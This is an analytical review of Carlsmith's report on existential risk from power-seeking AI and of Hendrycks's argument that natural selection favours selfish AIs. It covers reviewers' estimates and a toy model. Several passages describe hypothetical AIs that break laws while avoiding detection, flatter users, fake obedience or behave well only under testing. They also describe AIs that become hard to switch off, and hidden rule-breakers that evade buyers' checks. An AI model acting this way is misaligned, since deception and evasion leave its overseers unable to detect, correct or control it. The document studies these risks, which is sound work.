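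Ben Garfinkel was also sceptical of instrumental convergence, but found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject. His review's most interesting criticism is about what counts as an AI system. Thousands of people and many pieces of software worked together to develop the International Space Station. If AI takes over engineering, it may likewise do so as a large collection of parts, none of which has much of a plan. The danger might then lie in how people connect the parts, and companies might be a more useful comparison than human minds. Carlsmith agreed that this could matter. He replied that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a very big human would often be wrong.

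Garfinkel also had trouble picturing "permanent disempowerment", the outcome whose probability the report estimates. It might mean that all humans are dead or in prison, but it was unclear whether it also covered a future in which computer copies of human minds gradually gained most of the power through voluntary trade. Carlsmith called that an edge case that could well come up in practice. This ambiguity is an important weakness, because two reviewers who gave disempowerment the same probability may have been thinking of different events.

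Soares had the opposite complaint about the later premises. He thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so a useful warning would probably never come. If one did, he expected people to ignore it. His example was COVID-19, which did ten trillion dollars of damage. He predicted that governments would still not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that the world had reacted strongly to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He thought that an AI system killing 50 million people would lead to research bans and possibly threats of war. Soares conceded that this might happen, but still considered a disaster of that size unlikely.

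Some people outside the commissioned reviews also produced estimates. Rohin Shah, who had given Carlsmith comments on an early draft, summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter in December 2021. Shah assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, got 3%, and on reflection raised this to about 4%. That is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but the two estimates are not independent, because Shah and Carlsmith talk to each other about AI risk.

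### The superforecasters

Most of the reviewers already knew the field. To get a view from outside it, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews and forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

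The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, and reopened the forecasts for a last round in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the medians from that round in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Those medians include forecasts from superforecasters who joined after the original 21.

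| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build these systems and that the systems would be hard to align, but they were much more optimistic about how people would respond. They differed most on disempowerment, where their probability was one eighth of Carlsmith's.

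The forecasters also gave a median probability of 40% to the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to them on this, because the question is largely philosophical. Replacing their 40% with 95% would raise the product of their medians only from about 0.2% to about 0.5%.

Some of the superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070, half their figure for APS systems by the same date. The definitions differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap. Perhaps some forecasters had fairly weak systems in mind when they answered the questions about APS systems, which might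 also help explain why they thought people could keep such systems under control.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little after this. The written arguments had not persuaded him, superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. Those are reasonable grounds for caution, but the first has a weakness. As Carlsmith acknowledged, any advantage superforecasters have may well lie in how they weigh considerations that everybody knows about. That skill is hard to put into a written argument.

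### Does multiplying six numbers give too low an answer?

Soares agreed with much of the report's framing, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he objected to the way it reaches a total. People who want to seem reasonable avoid very high probabilities. If they give each of *n* steps about 50%, the answer will be

1 / 2ⁿ

whatever the argument is about. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. He called this the multi-stage fallacy.

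If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, the product is the probability that all six are true, but forecasters can find it psychologically difficult to make that assumption fully. Suppose that power-seeking AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, alignment turned out to be hard, somebody used the systems anyway and no warning was enough. Those failures probably have a common cause, such as incompetent governments or AI that improves too fast for anyone to keep up, which would also make the next failure more likely. A forecaster who doesn't fully account for this will set the probability of disempowerment too low.

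Carlsmith knew about this problem when he wrote the report, and he restated the argument with three premises in an appendix. He gave 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for a catastrophe given the first two, which comes to about 4.6%. This is only a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep the versions consistent.

The appendix also reverses the premises to estimate the chance that things go well. Soares pointed out that this does not remove the bias. Humanity avoids this particular catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false, so each extra premise adds another way to be safe. To show how much the choice of format matters, he made up an argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Somebody trying to sound reasonable might give these probabilities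 of 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that this argument depends on survival really requiring all three, which is far from certain. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance.

Lifland had a related worry that readers who go through the premises tend to consider whether a particular AI system would take over, when what matters is whether the world reaches a point where nobody, among many companies and governments, releases a system that could. Lifland compared this to a board game in which good players look for positions they can win from. Carlsmith agreed that the report could emphasize the need for such a state more, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI and disasters unrelated to it. Lifland replied that one can ask which situations would be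 stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking whether they would be ideal.

Carlsmith's main defence was that some arguments do have many steps, and the probabilities of those steps should be multiplied. He did not think he had added steps artificially, because almost any story of an AI takeover involves people building the systems, the systems doing enormous damage and humans losing power. He also doubted that disasters outside his premises made up close to half of the risk. He conceded that a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment might be more closely linked than his numbers implied, and he was considering raising the figure for disempowerment. Doubling it to 80% would double the total to about 10%.

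The reviewers' own numbers allow a rough test, because some of them gave an overall estimate that was more than the product of their premises:

| | Product of the six premises | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 1% |

All three gaps go in the direction Soares predicted. But Soares included some scenarios outside the six premises in his overall figure, and Kokotajlo may have too. The superforecasters' gap could come partly from using medians, since the median of their overall estimates need not equal the product of their median estimates for each premise. Several other reviewers, including Lifland, got their totals by multiplying their probabilities for the premises, so those totals provide no evidence on this question.

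If Carlsmith's estimate were too low by the same proportion as Soares's or Kokotajlo's, the corrected figure would be roughly 6% to 8%. Using the superforecasters' ratio, it would be about 25%. The objection is therefore a good reason to treat 5% as too low, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares and Carlsmith mainly disagree about AI and about how competently people would respond to it. In his replies, Carlsmith similarly attributed the gap to his real doubts about many premises to which Soares gave more than 90%.

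### How this compares with journal review

Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, solicited the reviews of his report and paid for most of the superforecaster project. Two of the reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares, had commented on earlier stages of the report, and Carlsmith thanks them in the acknowledgements. By contrast, a journal editor chooses reviewers who are supposed to have no stake in the paper, and reviewers at a conference such as NeurIPS are not told who wrote it.

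Many of the reviewers Open Philanthropy chose disagreed with Carlsmith, though. Seven of the twelve whose numbers are public put the risk below his 5%, some far below, while Soares thought the report badly understated the risk. Readers can see who held which view, what numbers they gave and, in many cases, how Carlsmith answered. Hardly any journals disclose this much about their reviews. Carlsmith edited a few entries in the public spreadsheet of superforecasters' numbers where he thought a figure did not match the written review, but he disclosed the changes.

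None of the reviewers could have stopped publication or required changes. The report was already public when Soares commented on it, and Carlsmith added Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews and the superforecasters' results after he had posted it to arXiv. A journal editor could have insisted that Carlsmith settle Garfinkel's question about what disempowerment means before the paper was accepted. Without an editor, Carlsmith could answer it in a comment and leave the text as it was.

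A journal probably wouldn't have done much better on the probabilities. Its two or three reviewers might have been Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, or Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the two groups would have asked for opposite changes. With twelve sets of numbers in public, readers can at least see how little agreement there was.

### The chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length. In an audio recording, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, he described the shortened report as forthcoming in a collection from Oxford University Press. The press published it in September 2025 as chapter 22 of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. The book has 30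 essays by supporters and critics and is free to read.

The chapter's title, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", is no longer phrased as a question, as the report's was. In the version Carlsmith posted before publication, the conclusion also changes the risk estimate to more than 10%, a figure he had already added to the long report in a note. He now also called it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents would become possible and affordable within his lifetime.

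The editors announced the book as the first peer-reviewed edited volume on longtermism, so Carlsmith's argument has had some form of peer review. They did not say whether referees examined each chapter in detail or assessed the collection as a whole, and the referees' reports are not public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the referees asked for changes to the argument, or how much of the cutting was done only to fit a fifty-page report into a book.

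The long version remains unrefereed, but it is the version researchers had been using for years. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, has an appendix matching its claims to the report's six premises.

Thorstad, one of the book's three editors, had put the risk at one in five million, the lowest estimate of any named reviewer of the report. An editor who thinks the risk is that low can still think the case for it deserves a chapter, and peer review requires no more than that. Acceptance by Oxford is a sign that the argument met an academic standard, but it is hardly evidence that 10% is closer to the truth than 1%.

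## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans

Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on how hard it is to train AI systems that don't seek power. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, posted to arXiv in March, Hendrycks (2023) argues that people could lose control of AI even if some developers learn to train such systems. The paper treats AI development as a case of evolution, in which companies and governments copy the systems that work best for them and drop the rest. After many rounds of this, the most common systems will be the ones that are good at spreading, whether or not they are good for people.

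The argument has two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them. A premise about what *may* happen doesn't establish what will probably happen, so he also has to show that competition will be strong and that safety measures won't offset it. In course slides that share the paper's title, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2024) drops the "may" from the main claim, writing that natural selection "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs", but he keeps it in the outline that follows.

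### How competition could favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks tells two stories about the future. In the optimistic one, a lab called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI. Its researchers are trustworthy, know how to make the AI benefit everyone, and sell it at a price that discourages others from building their own. Natural selection has little variation to act on, because one group decides what nearly all advanced AIs are like. Hendrycks considers this scenario highly improbable.

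In the other story, many companies adapt AI agents to their own needs. They check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking slows them down. Eventually the agents control bank accounts and hire and fire people. Some companies tell their agents "don't break the law", while less responsible ones say "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser rule has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. Later, AIs design new AIs, and people lose their influence over what those new AIs are like.

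The looser rule is an advantage only if the agent is good at judging when it will get caught. An agent that often misjudges this could cost its owner more than it earns.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and pick up abilities that their developers did not plan. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb. Each change made AI more useful and harder to understand. This fits the argument, although Deep Blue was safe largely because it could only play chess.

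Competition can also make people accept risks they recognise. In a hypothetical war, military leaders think that giving AIs more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they are certain to lose the war if the enemy does it and they don't. Both sides might well take the risk.

### What "selfish" means

The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get into a grazing animal, infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep may eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. These behaviours persist because they spread the animals' genes, not because the animals are wicked.

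Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biological sense, to mean behaviour that helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Altruistic behaviour helps others to spread theirs. A lion's information is in its genes, and an AI's could be in its code or in habits that other AIs imitate. An AI that is generous to other AIs but not to people also counts as selfish, because AIs carry similar information. He compares such an AI to a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder and so saves relatives that share its genes.

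Selfishness in this sense requires no intent. Hendrycks would often call it selfish when an AI takes over a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which restates the argument, adds that such an AI may not even know what a human is. This definition is broad enough to include a spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers.

But Hendrycks also writes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". This is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow from the biological definition of selfishness. Wheat has spread its genes over much of the world by being useful to people. To show that selfish AIs would be indifferent to humans, the argument also needs a reason to think that serving people will stop being a good way for AIs to spread.

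### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection can operate without genes. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which it occurs, and Hendrycks applies them to many things besides living organisms, including web browsers.

| Condition | Meaning | Web browsers |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ | Browsers had different features, speed and security |
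| Retention | Later versions resemble earlier ones | Google builds each version of Chrome on the last |
| Differential fitness | Some variants spread more than others | Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome |

Fitness here just means how much something spreads. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, but it still died out. Microsoft then built the replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome.

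Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because he expects there to be many of them. A single all-powerful AI would have to appear almost overnight, before others had spread, and he thinks gradual progress is more likely. Customers will also want different AIs, since an army needs one for defence and a company needs one that makes money. Variety is also useful because several AI systems working together usually give more accurate answers than one. People might at first add useful variety to a group of AIs, but he doubts this would last, because AIs would become so much more capable that including people would be like adding toddlers to a jury of adults.

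Retention is easy to satisfy. Developers can copy an AI exactly or modify an earlier version, and AIs can imitate each other or create training data for their successors. Even when developers train a new model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Very fast progress wouldn't prevent retention, because each version would still resemble the one before it.

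Hendrycks argues that AIs will differ in fitness because people will use and copy some more than others. An AI can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful, so one that tells people what they want to hear may spread more than one that corrects them. He also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other deeply involved in a company's daily work. The company is more likely to keep the second, because losing it would be inconvenient, whether or not that AI wants to survive.

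According to Hendrycks, Lewontin's conditions bring the danger out of "the realm of speculation" and make it a question of degree. This claims too much, because the conditions are very easy to meet. His own appendix lists musical genres, legal systems and car designs as things that also evolve this way. He explains that advanced AIs are more worrying because they could act on their own, unlike cars, and exist without people, unlike political parties. But meeting the conditions shows only that some traits will spread, not that those traits will be harmful or spread fast enough to matter. He accepts that the strength of selection is an open question, and says it depends on how quickly AIs adapt, how much they vary and how intensely companies and countries compete.

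### The Price equation

Hendrycks says that the Price equation, a 1970 formula for how the average value of a trait changes over time, formally justifies the three conditions. He refers to it several times but never writes it out or builds a model on it. The lack of a model was the main complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

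Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation and explains what it can and can't do. In slightly simpler notation, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

- *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, z̄ is the average across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- *w* is an individual's relative fitness, or how much it contributes to the next generation compared with the average individual. The average of *w* is always 1.
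- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection term. This covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring or copies.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term. Δ*z* is the difference between an individual and its own offspring, and the term averages these differences, giving more weight to individuals with more offspring. If every copy is perfect, it is zero.

The selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. This connects the equation to Lewontin's conditions. The variance is zero if individuals don't vary, and the slope is zero if the trait has no link to fitness. If offspring don't resemble their parents at all, the transmission term cancels out the effect of selection.

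The following example and its numbers were made up for this reference. Suppose half of AI agents follow rules strictly and have a fitness of 1.0, while the other half bend the rules and have a fitness of 1.1. This means that for every 100 copies companies make of the rule followers, they make 110 of the rule benders. Let *z* be 1 for a bender and 0 for a follower, so that its mean, z̄, is the benders' share of the population.

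Average fitness is 1.05, so a bender's relative fitness is 1.1 / 1.05, or about 1.048. The selection term is then

Cov(*w*, *z*) = E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*) ≈ (0.5 × 1.048) − (1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.024

With perfect copying the transmission term is zero, so the benders' share rises by 2.4 percentage points. After *n* generations it is

1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 1)

| Generations | Share of rule benders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
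| 1 | 52.4% |
| 10 | about 72% |
| 50 | about 99% |

Fifty generations of AI agents would take fifty years if companies replaced their agents annually, but only about a year if they replaced them weekly. This is why Hendrycks so strongly emphasizes how quickly AIs could change.

The result assumes that bending the rules gives the same 10% advantage in every generation, however common it becomes. In practice, regulators might start looking for rule benders once there were a lot of them. The example also assumes that the population is large enough for luck not to matter, that no third type of agent appears, and that nobody corrects the benders.

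If developers retrained every new generation and this turned 5% of the benders' copies into rule followers, the benders would settle at 45% of the population instead of taking over. If retraining corrected more than one in eleven of those copies, the benders would die out. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that competition would make people bad at this kind of deliberate selection, but he doesn't estimate how strong either force would be.

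The Price equation also can't show whether rule-bending AIs really have an advantage. Gardner stresses that it is an identity, which follows from the definitions of its terms, and that predicting what will happen takes a more detailed model. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's answer that the team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is just what a child learning the game needs to know, and values the equation as a general definition of selection.

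Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, have since applied the equation to the training of language models. Their population consists of a model's possible answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common if it tended to occur in high-reward answers. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, which was sometimes wrong. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how much wrong hints swayed the model. The equation closely tracked how that influence changed during training.

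So selection during training can spread traits that nobody asked for. But this happened among the answers of a single model, under a reward that researchers chose. It is weak evidence about which AI agents companies will copy, or whether those agents will be selfish.

### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Evolution also produces a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would mostly lead AIs to cooperate with each other.

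One explanation for altruism is reciprocity. Animals and people help those who may help them later, or help others to gain a good reputation. Reciprocity could lead AIs to help people while the two are about equally capable, but Hendrycks expects AIs to gain little from helping people once AIs are far more capable, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. He makes the same argument about trade in an appendix.

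Another is kin selection, in which an individual helps relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, gives the standard condition, known as Hamilton's rule:

*br* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *r* is how closely the two are related and *c* is the cost to the helper. If an AI lost one unit of fitness by helping a person and the person gained ten, *r* would have to be above 0.1. Hendrycks notes that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and thinks AIs and people are far too different for *r* to be that high.

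However, Hendrycks states the rule backwards. He writes that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness, but it should be smaller. This doesn't affect his conclusion, since a relatedness close to zero fails the correct rule, but a referee who worked on evolution would probably have caught the error.

Hendrycks treats group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, as a separate mechanism from kin selection. He argues that groups made up only of AIs would do better than mixed ones, and that group selection worsens conflict between groups. Chimpanzees, for instance, are often kind within their own troop and vicious to others. But Gardner explains that the Price equation has largely resolved the debate between kin selection and group selection by showing that they are two ways of describing the same thing. The paper's arguments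 against kin selection and group selection therefore rule out a single mechanism.

In response to the suggestion that smarter AIs might also be more moral, Hendrycks argues that relying on this means accepting three claims: that reason can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and that AIs will act on them. Any of these could be false. A powerful AI that wanted to maximize total pleasure might decide to replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. One that followed Kant's ethics might refuse to lie to people or kill them, yet do nothing to help them live well.

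The moral argument shows that people shouldn't bet their future on AIs becoming good by themselves, but not that AIs are unlikely to do so. The arguments about reciprocity, trade and group selection all depend on the prediction that people will eventually have almost nothing to offer that AIs couldn't get more cheaply from each other.

### Proposed remedies

Hendrycks doesn't think any single safety measure would be enough. He compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but can block the light together if the holes are in different places.

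Hendrycks argues that developers should start by choosing training objectives that leave less room for reward hacking. Objectives can also be too narrow, so he suggests that an AI could simulate a "moral parliament". If people thought there was a 40% chance that utilitarianism was correct and a 30% chance each for Kant's ethics and virtue ethics, each theory would get a matching share of the delegates. The delegates would bargain and vote, and the AI would do what they decided.

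An AI could behave well only when people are testing it, so Hendrycks also wants safeguards inside the system. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the AI takes them. For this idea he draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whose *Moral Origins* was one of two books that inspired the paper, according to Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World*. Researchers could also build tools that inspect an AI for signs of deception. Making AIs report their beliefs honestly would help too, but an AI that had deceived itself could honestly report that a dangerous plan was safe. People also deceive themselves. In one survey, 94% of academics put themselves in the top half of their field.

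Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that band together, with help from people, to stop any one AI from seizing too much power. Boehm argued that early humans dealt with would-be tyrants in a similar way. Hendrycks acknowledges that the group would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that the result would be catastrophic if the group's members turned against people.

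The paper ends with three recommendations. Hendrycks calls for more research on AI safety. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and against building AIs that can suffer or deserve rights. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competitive pressure on them. The last recommendation would remove the cause of the problem, but if he is right about how strongly competition drives them, it will also be the hardest to carry out.

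### How this differs from accounts based on flawed training

In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts his argument with accounts in which training goes wrong and produces a dangerous AI. For instance, an AI might come to value money or power for its own sake because these helped it reach other goals during training.

| | Flawed training | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that matter | One in the top lab's server room | Many, acting in the world |
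| Typical disaster | A fanatical AI suddenly wipes people out | People slowly become a second-class species |
| Misalignment | Any amount is fatal | Some is inevitable, and the amount matters |
| What would help | One airtight technical solution | Many partial measures, technical and social |

A famous example of the older view is an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would compete poorly in a world with many AIs, because the others wouldn't waste effort on a senseless obsession. Extreme power-seeking could also make an AI less fit, so he doesn't treat it as the inevitable result of pursuing almost any goal.

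Hendrycks's argument differs less from Carlsmith's report, which he cites. Carlsmith also avoided assuming that a single AI takes over, and worried that cautious developers would fall behind. The two kinds of account are also compatible, since flawed training could produce the first selfish AIs and competition could then multiply them. Selection can only spread traits that already exist. In the toy version that Soubki and colleagues tested, a trait that no answer displayed could not become more common.

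### Publication and the article in TIME

Hendrycks posted the fourth version of the paper in July 2023. No journal or conference version seems to exist. He thanks Ivo Andrews, Kyle Gracey, David Lambert, Euan McLean, Justis Mills, Avital Morris, Jack Ryan and Thomas Woodside for help and feedback. The paper has no public reviews like those of Carlsmith's report.

The argument also appears in Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which Taylor & Francis published in 2024. According to the book's online section *Evolutionary Pressures*, people should by default expect these pressures to produce selfish AIs. Any reviewers the publisher used would have assessed the textbook, not the original paper.

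Hendrycks wrote the paper for a wide audience and reached a much wider one through TIME. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) appeared on the magazine's website on 31 May and in print as *Survival of the Fittest* in the 12 June issue. The article describes a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then control the inbox, then buy things, and who ends up in charge only in name. It explains Lewontin's conditions using the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Platforms keep the versions that hold people's attention and discontinue the others, so the most addictive ones survive.

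In his TIME article, Hendrycks gives three reasons to worry about natural selection among AIs: it makes them harder to control, tends to make them selfish, and favours those that people can't easily switch off. He calls for regulation before something goes wrong and for government funding of safety research, noting that corporate investment in AI rose from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021. The article leaves out the paper's Price equation and its discussion of how evolution produces cooperation, so readers saw the argument that selection favours selfish AIs without the main counterarguments that the paper tries to answer.

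## Answers to the natural selection argument from economics, philosophy and biology

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans in an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, within weeks of the preprint and before TIME published the argument. Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found the paper so convincing. Hendrycks was putting the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen asked how secure a model should be before a well-known researcher announces such a figure, and ended by asking whether Hendrycks might lower his to 79%.

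### A model in which buyers can object

Cowen wanted any model to account for people copying and recommending the AIs they like, as when users came to prefer GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Because few people want a ruthless assistant, he expected AIs to evolve to please us, at least for a while. He admitted that this depends on the job, and wondered whether finance bots would be the ones to end the world.

An employer who can't watch a worker all day can also use a contract that ties pay to results. In standard economic theory, such a contract can work as well as perfect supervision if the worker doesn't mind risk. A worker who dislikes risk will do less than the employer would want, though often still a fair amount. Cowen suggested that people could handle AIs in the same way, and would stop investing in any that did no useful work.

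A simple model is easy to build from the earlier example, in which companies make 110 copies of agents that bend rules for every 100 copies of agents that follow them. (The numbers are again only illustrative.) Suppose buyers catch a rule bender with probability *d*, and that getting caught lowers its fitness by *p*. Its average fitness is then

1.1 − *dp*

Rule followers have a fitness of 1, so the benders' share of the population shrinks whenever *dp* is more than 0.1. In the table, half of the agents start as benders and *p* is 0.2, so a caught bender gets 90 copies instead of 110.

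| Chance of catching a bender | Bender's average fitness | Benders after 10 generations | Benders after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 72% | 99% |
| 25% | 1.05 | 62% | 92% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 26% | 0.5% |

If the penalty is harsher, buyers don't have to catch as many benders. If they stopped copying any bender they caught altogether, they would need to catch just over one in eleven. So Cowen was right that fairly modest pickiness could reverse the trend.

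Hendrycks does describe an agent that responds to penalties. Its instructions allow it to risk getting caught breaking the law as long as the fines don't exceed the profits. In the model, that agent breaks rules exactly when *dp* is so small that breaking them is profitable.

The bigger difficulty is rule-bending that buyers don't notice. Suppose 1% of agents bend the rules and hide it, so buyers catch them only one time in ten. Half of the other agents follow the rules, and half bend them openly and are always caught. The hidden benders have an average fitness of 1.08.

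| Generation | Followers | Open benders | Hidden benders | Agents that buyers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 25% |
| 50 | 51% | 0.3% | 49% | 5% |
| 100 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 10% |

By generation 50, about half of all agents still bend the rules, but buyers catch only a tenth as many agents as they did at the start and would probably conclude that their policy had worked.

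This result assumes that hiding does not disadvantage the agent and that buyers never get better at detection. With the same penalty, buyers could also drive out the hidden benders by catching more than half of them. Contracts have the same problem, since they can only reward measurable results.

The model also assumes that buyers object to rule-bending. A company may be happy for its agent to cheat competitors, just as some successful companies pollute. An AI can please its user while harming others, and the penalty would then have to come from courts or regulators.

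### Dogs, spaniels and selfishness

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote the first full reply to Hendrycks's paper in a journal. Boudry, who had published on biological and cultural evolution, found the paper frightening and wanted to see whether it could be disproved. Friederich had published on AI safety and was much more worried about AI than Boudry. In a forum post, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry wrote that he hoped their biases had cancelled out.

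*Philosophical Studies* had accepted Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* by September 2024, eighteen months after Hendrycks's preprint. They agree with Hendrycks that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they think very little follows from this about what will evolve.

They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, organisms copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, and the changes from one generation to the next are mostly small. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and compete but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

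AI development looks marginal too. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors' models, whereas animals inherit nearly all their traits from their parents. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, and they have some idea in advance of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich also complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether most of the variation among AIs will come from copying errors or from designers who introduce it deliberately.

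They think the most important difference is that people decide which AIs to keep. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and people often kill dogs that attack them. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more puppies than others, yet they are close to the opposite of selfish animals.

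Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which also covers dog breeding, to argue that natural selection applies to AI, but his prediction that AIs will be selfish relies on how selection works in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. This is a strong objection to the paper, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

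A defender of Hendrycks could say that even a cocker spaniel is selfish in the biological sense, because its floppy ears get people to breed more cocker spaniels. Boudry and Friederich accept this way of talking but find it pointless, since people's liking for floppy ears already explains the ears. The selfishness that would make an AI dangerous is the ordinary kind, where it wants to go on existing regardless of what its designers want.

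They don't claim that domesticated AIs would be safe. Breeders have made some dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could do the same with AIs.

Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that an AI could work out what its designers are selecting for and fake it. They answer that an AI with a reason to fake obedience must already be selfish, so the faking can't explain how it became selfish. Natural selection could explain it only if many generations of AIs each became slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and stopping it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

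The hidden benders in the model spread in roughly this way, but the model assumes that a few exist at the start. Training could produce them, for example through instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich set aside. Their paper therefore doesn't rule out that training and competition together produce selfish AIs.

### Can people choose what to select for?

Hendrycks had anticipated part of the objection. In an appendix, he explains why he doesn't distinguish natural selection from artificial selection, in which people choose. Managers and generals may formally decide which AIs to use, but competition limits their options. If a company has to pick the most competitive AI to stay in business, he sees little point in calling this artificial selection, and on this view nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

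He adds that selecting against selfishness may make an AI less competitive, and that people may wait too long to do it. Nobody can now shut down the internet and rebuild it with better security, and the same could become true of AIs that businesses and governments depend on.

Both sides cite Godfrey-Smith. Hendrycks quotes his remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". Boudry and Friederich agree, but point out that artificial selection matters a great deal for predicting what an animal or an AI will be like. For example, the same theory explains how wolves and spaniels evolved, but knowing that people bred spaniels helps predict that they will be safer to live with.

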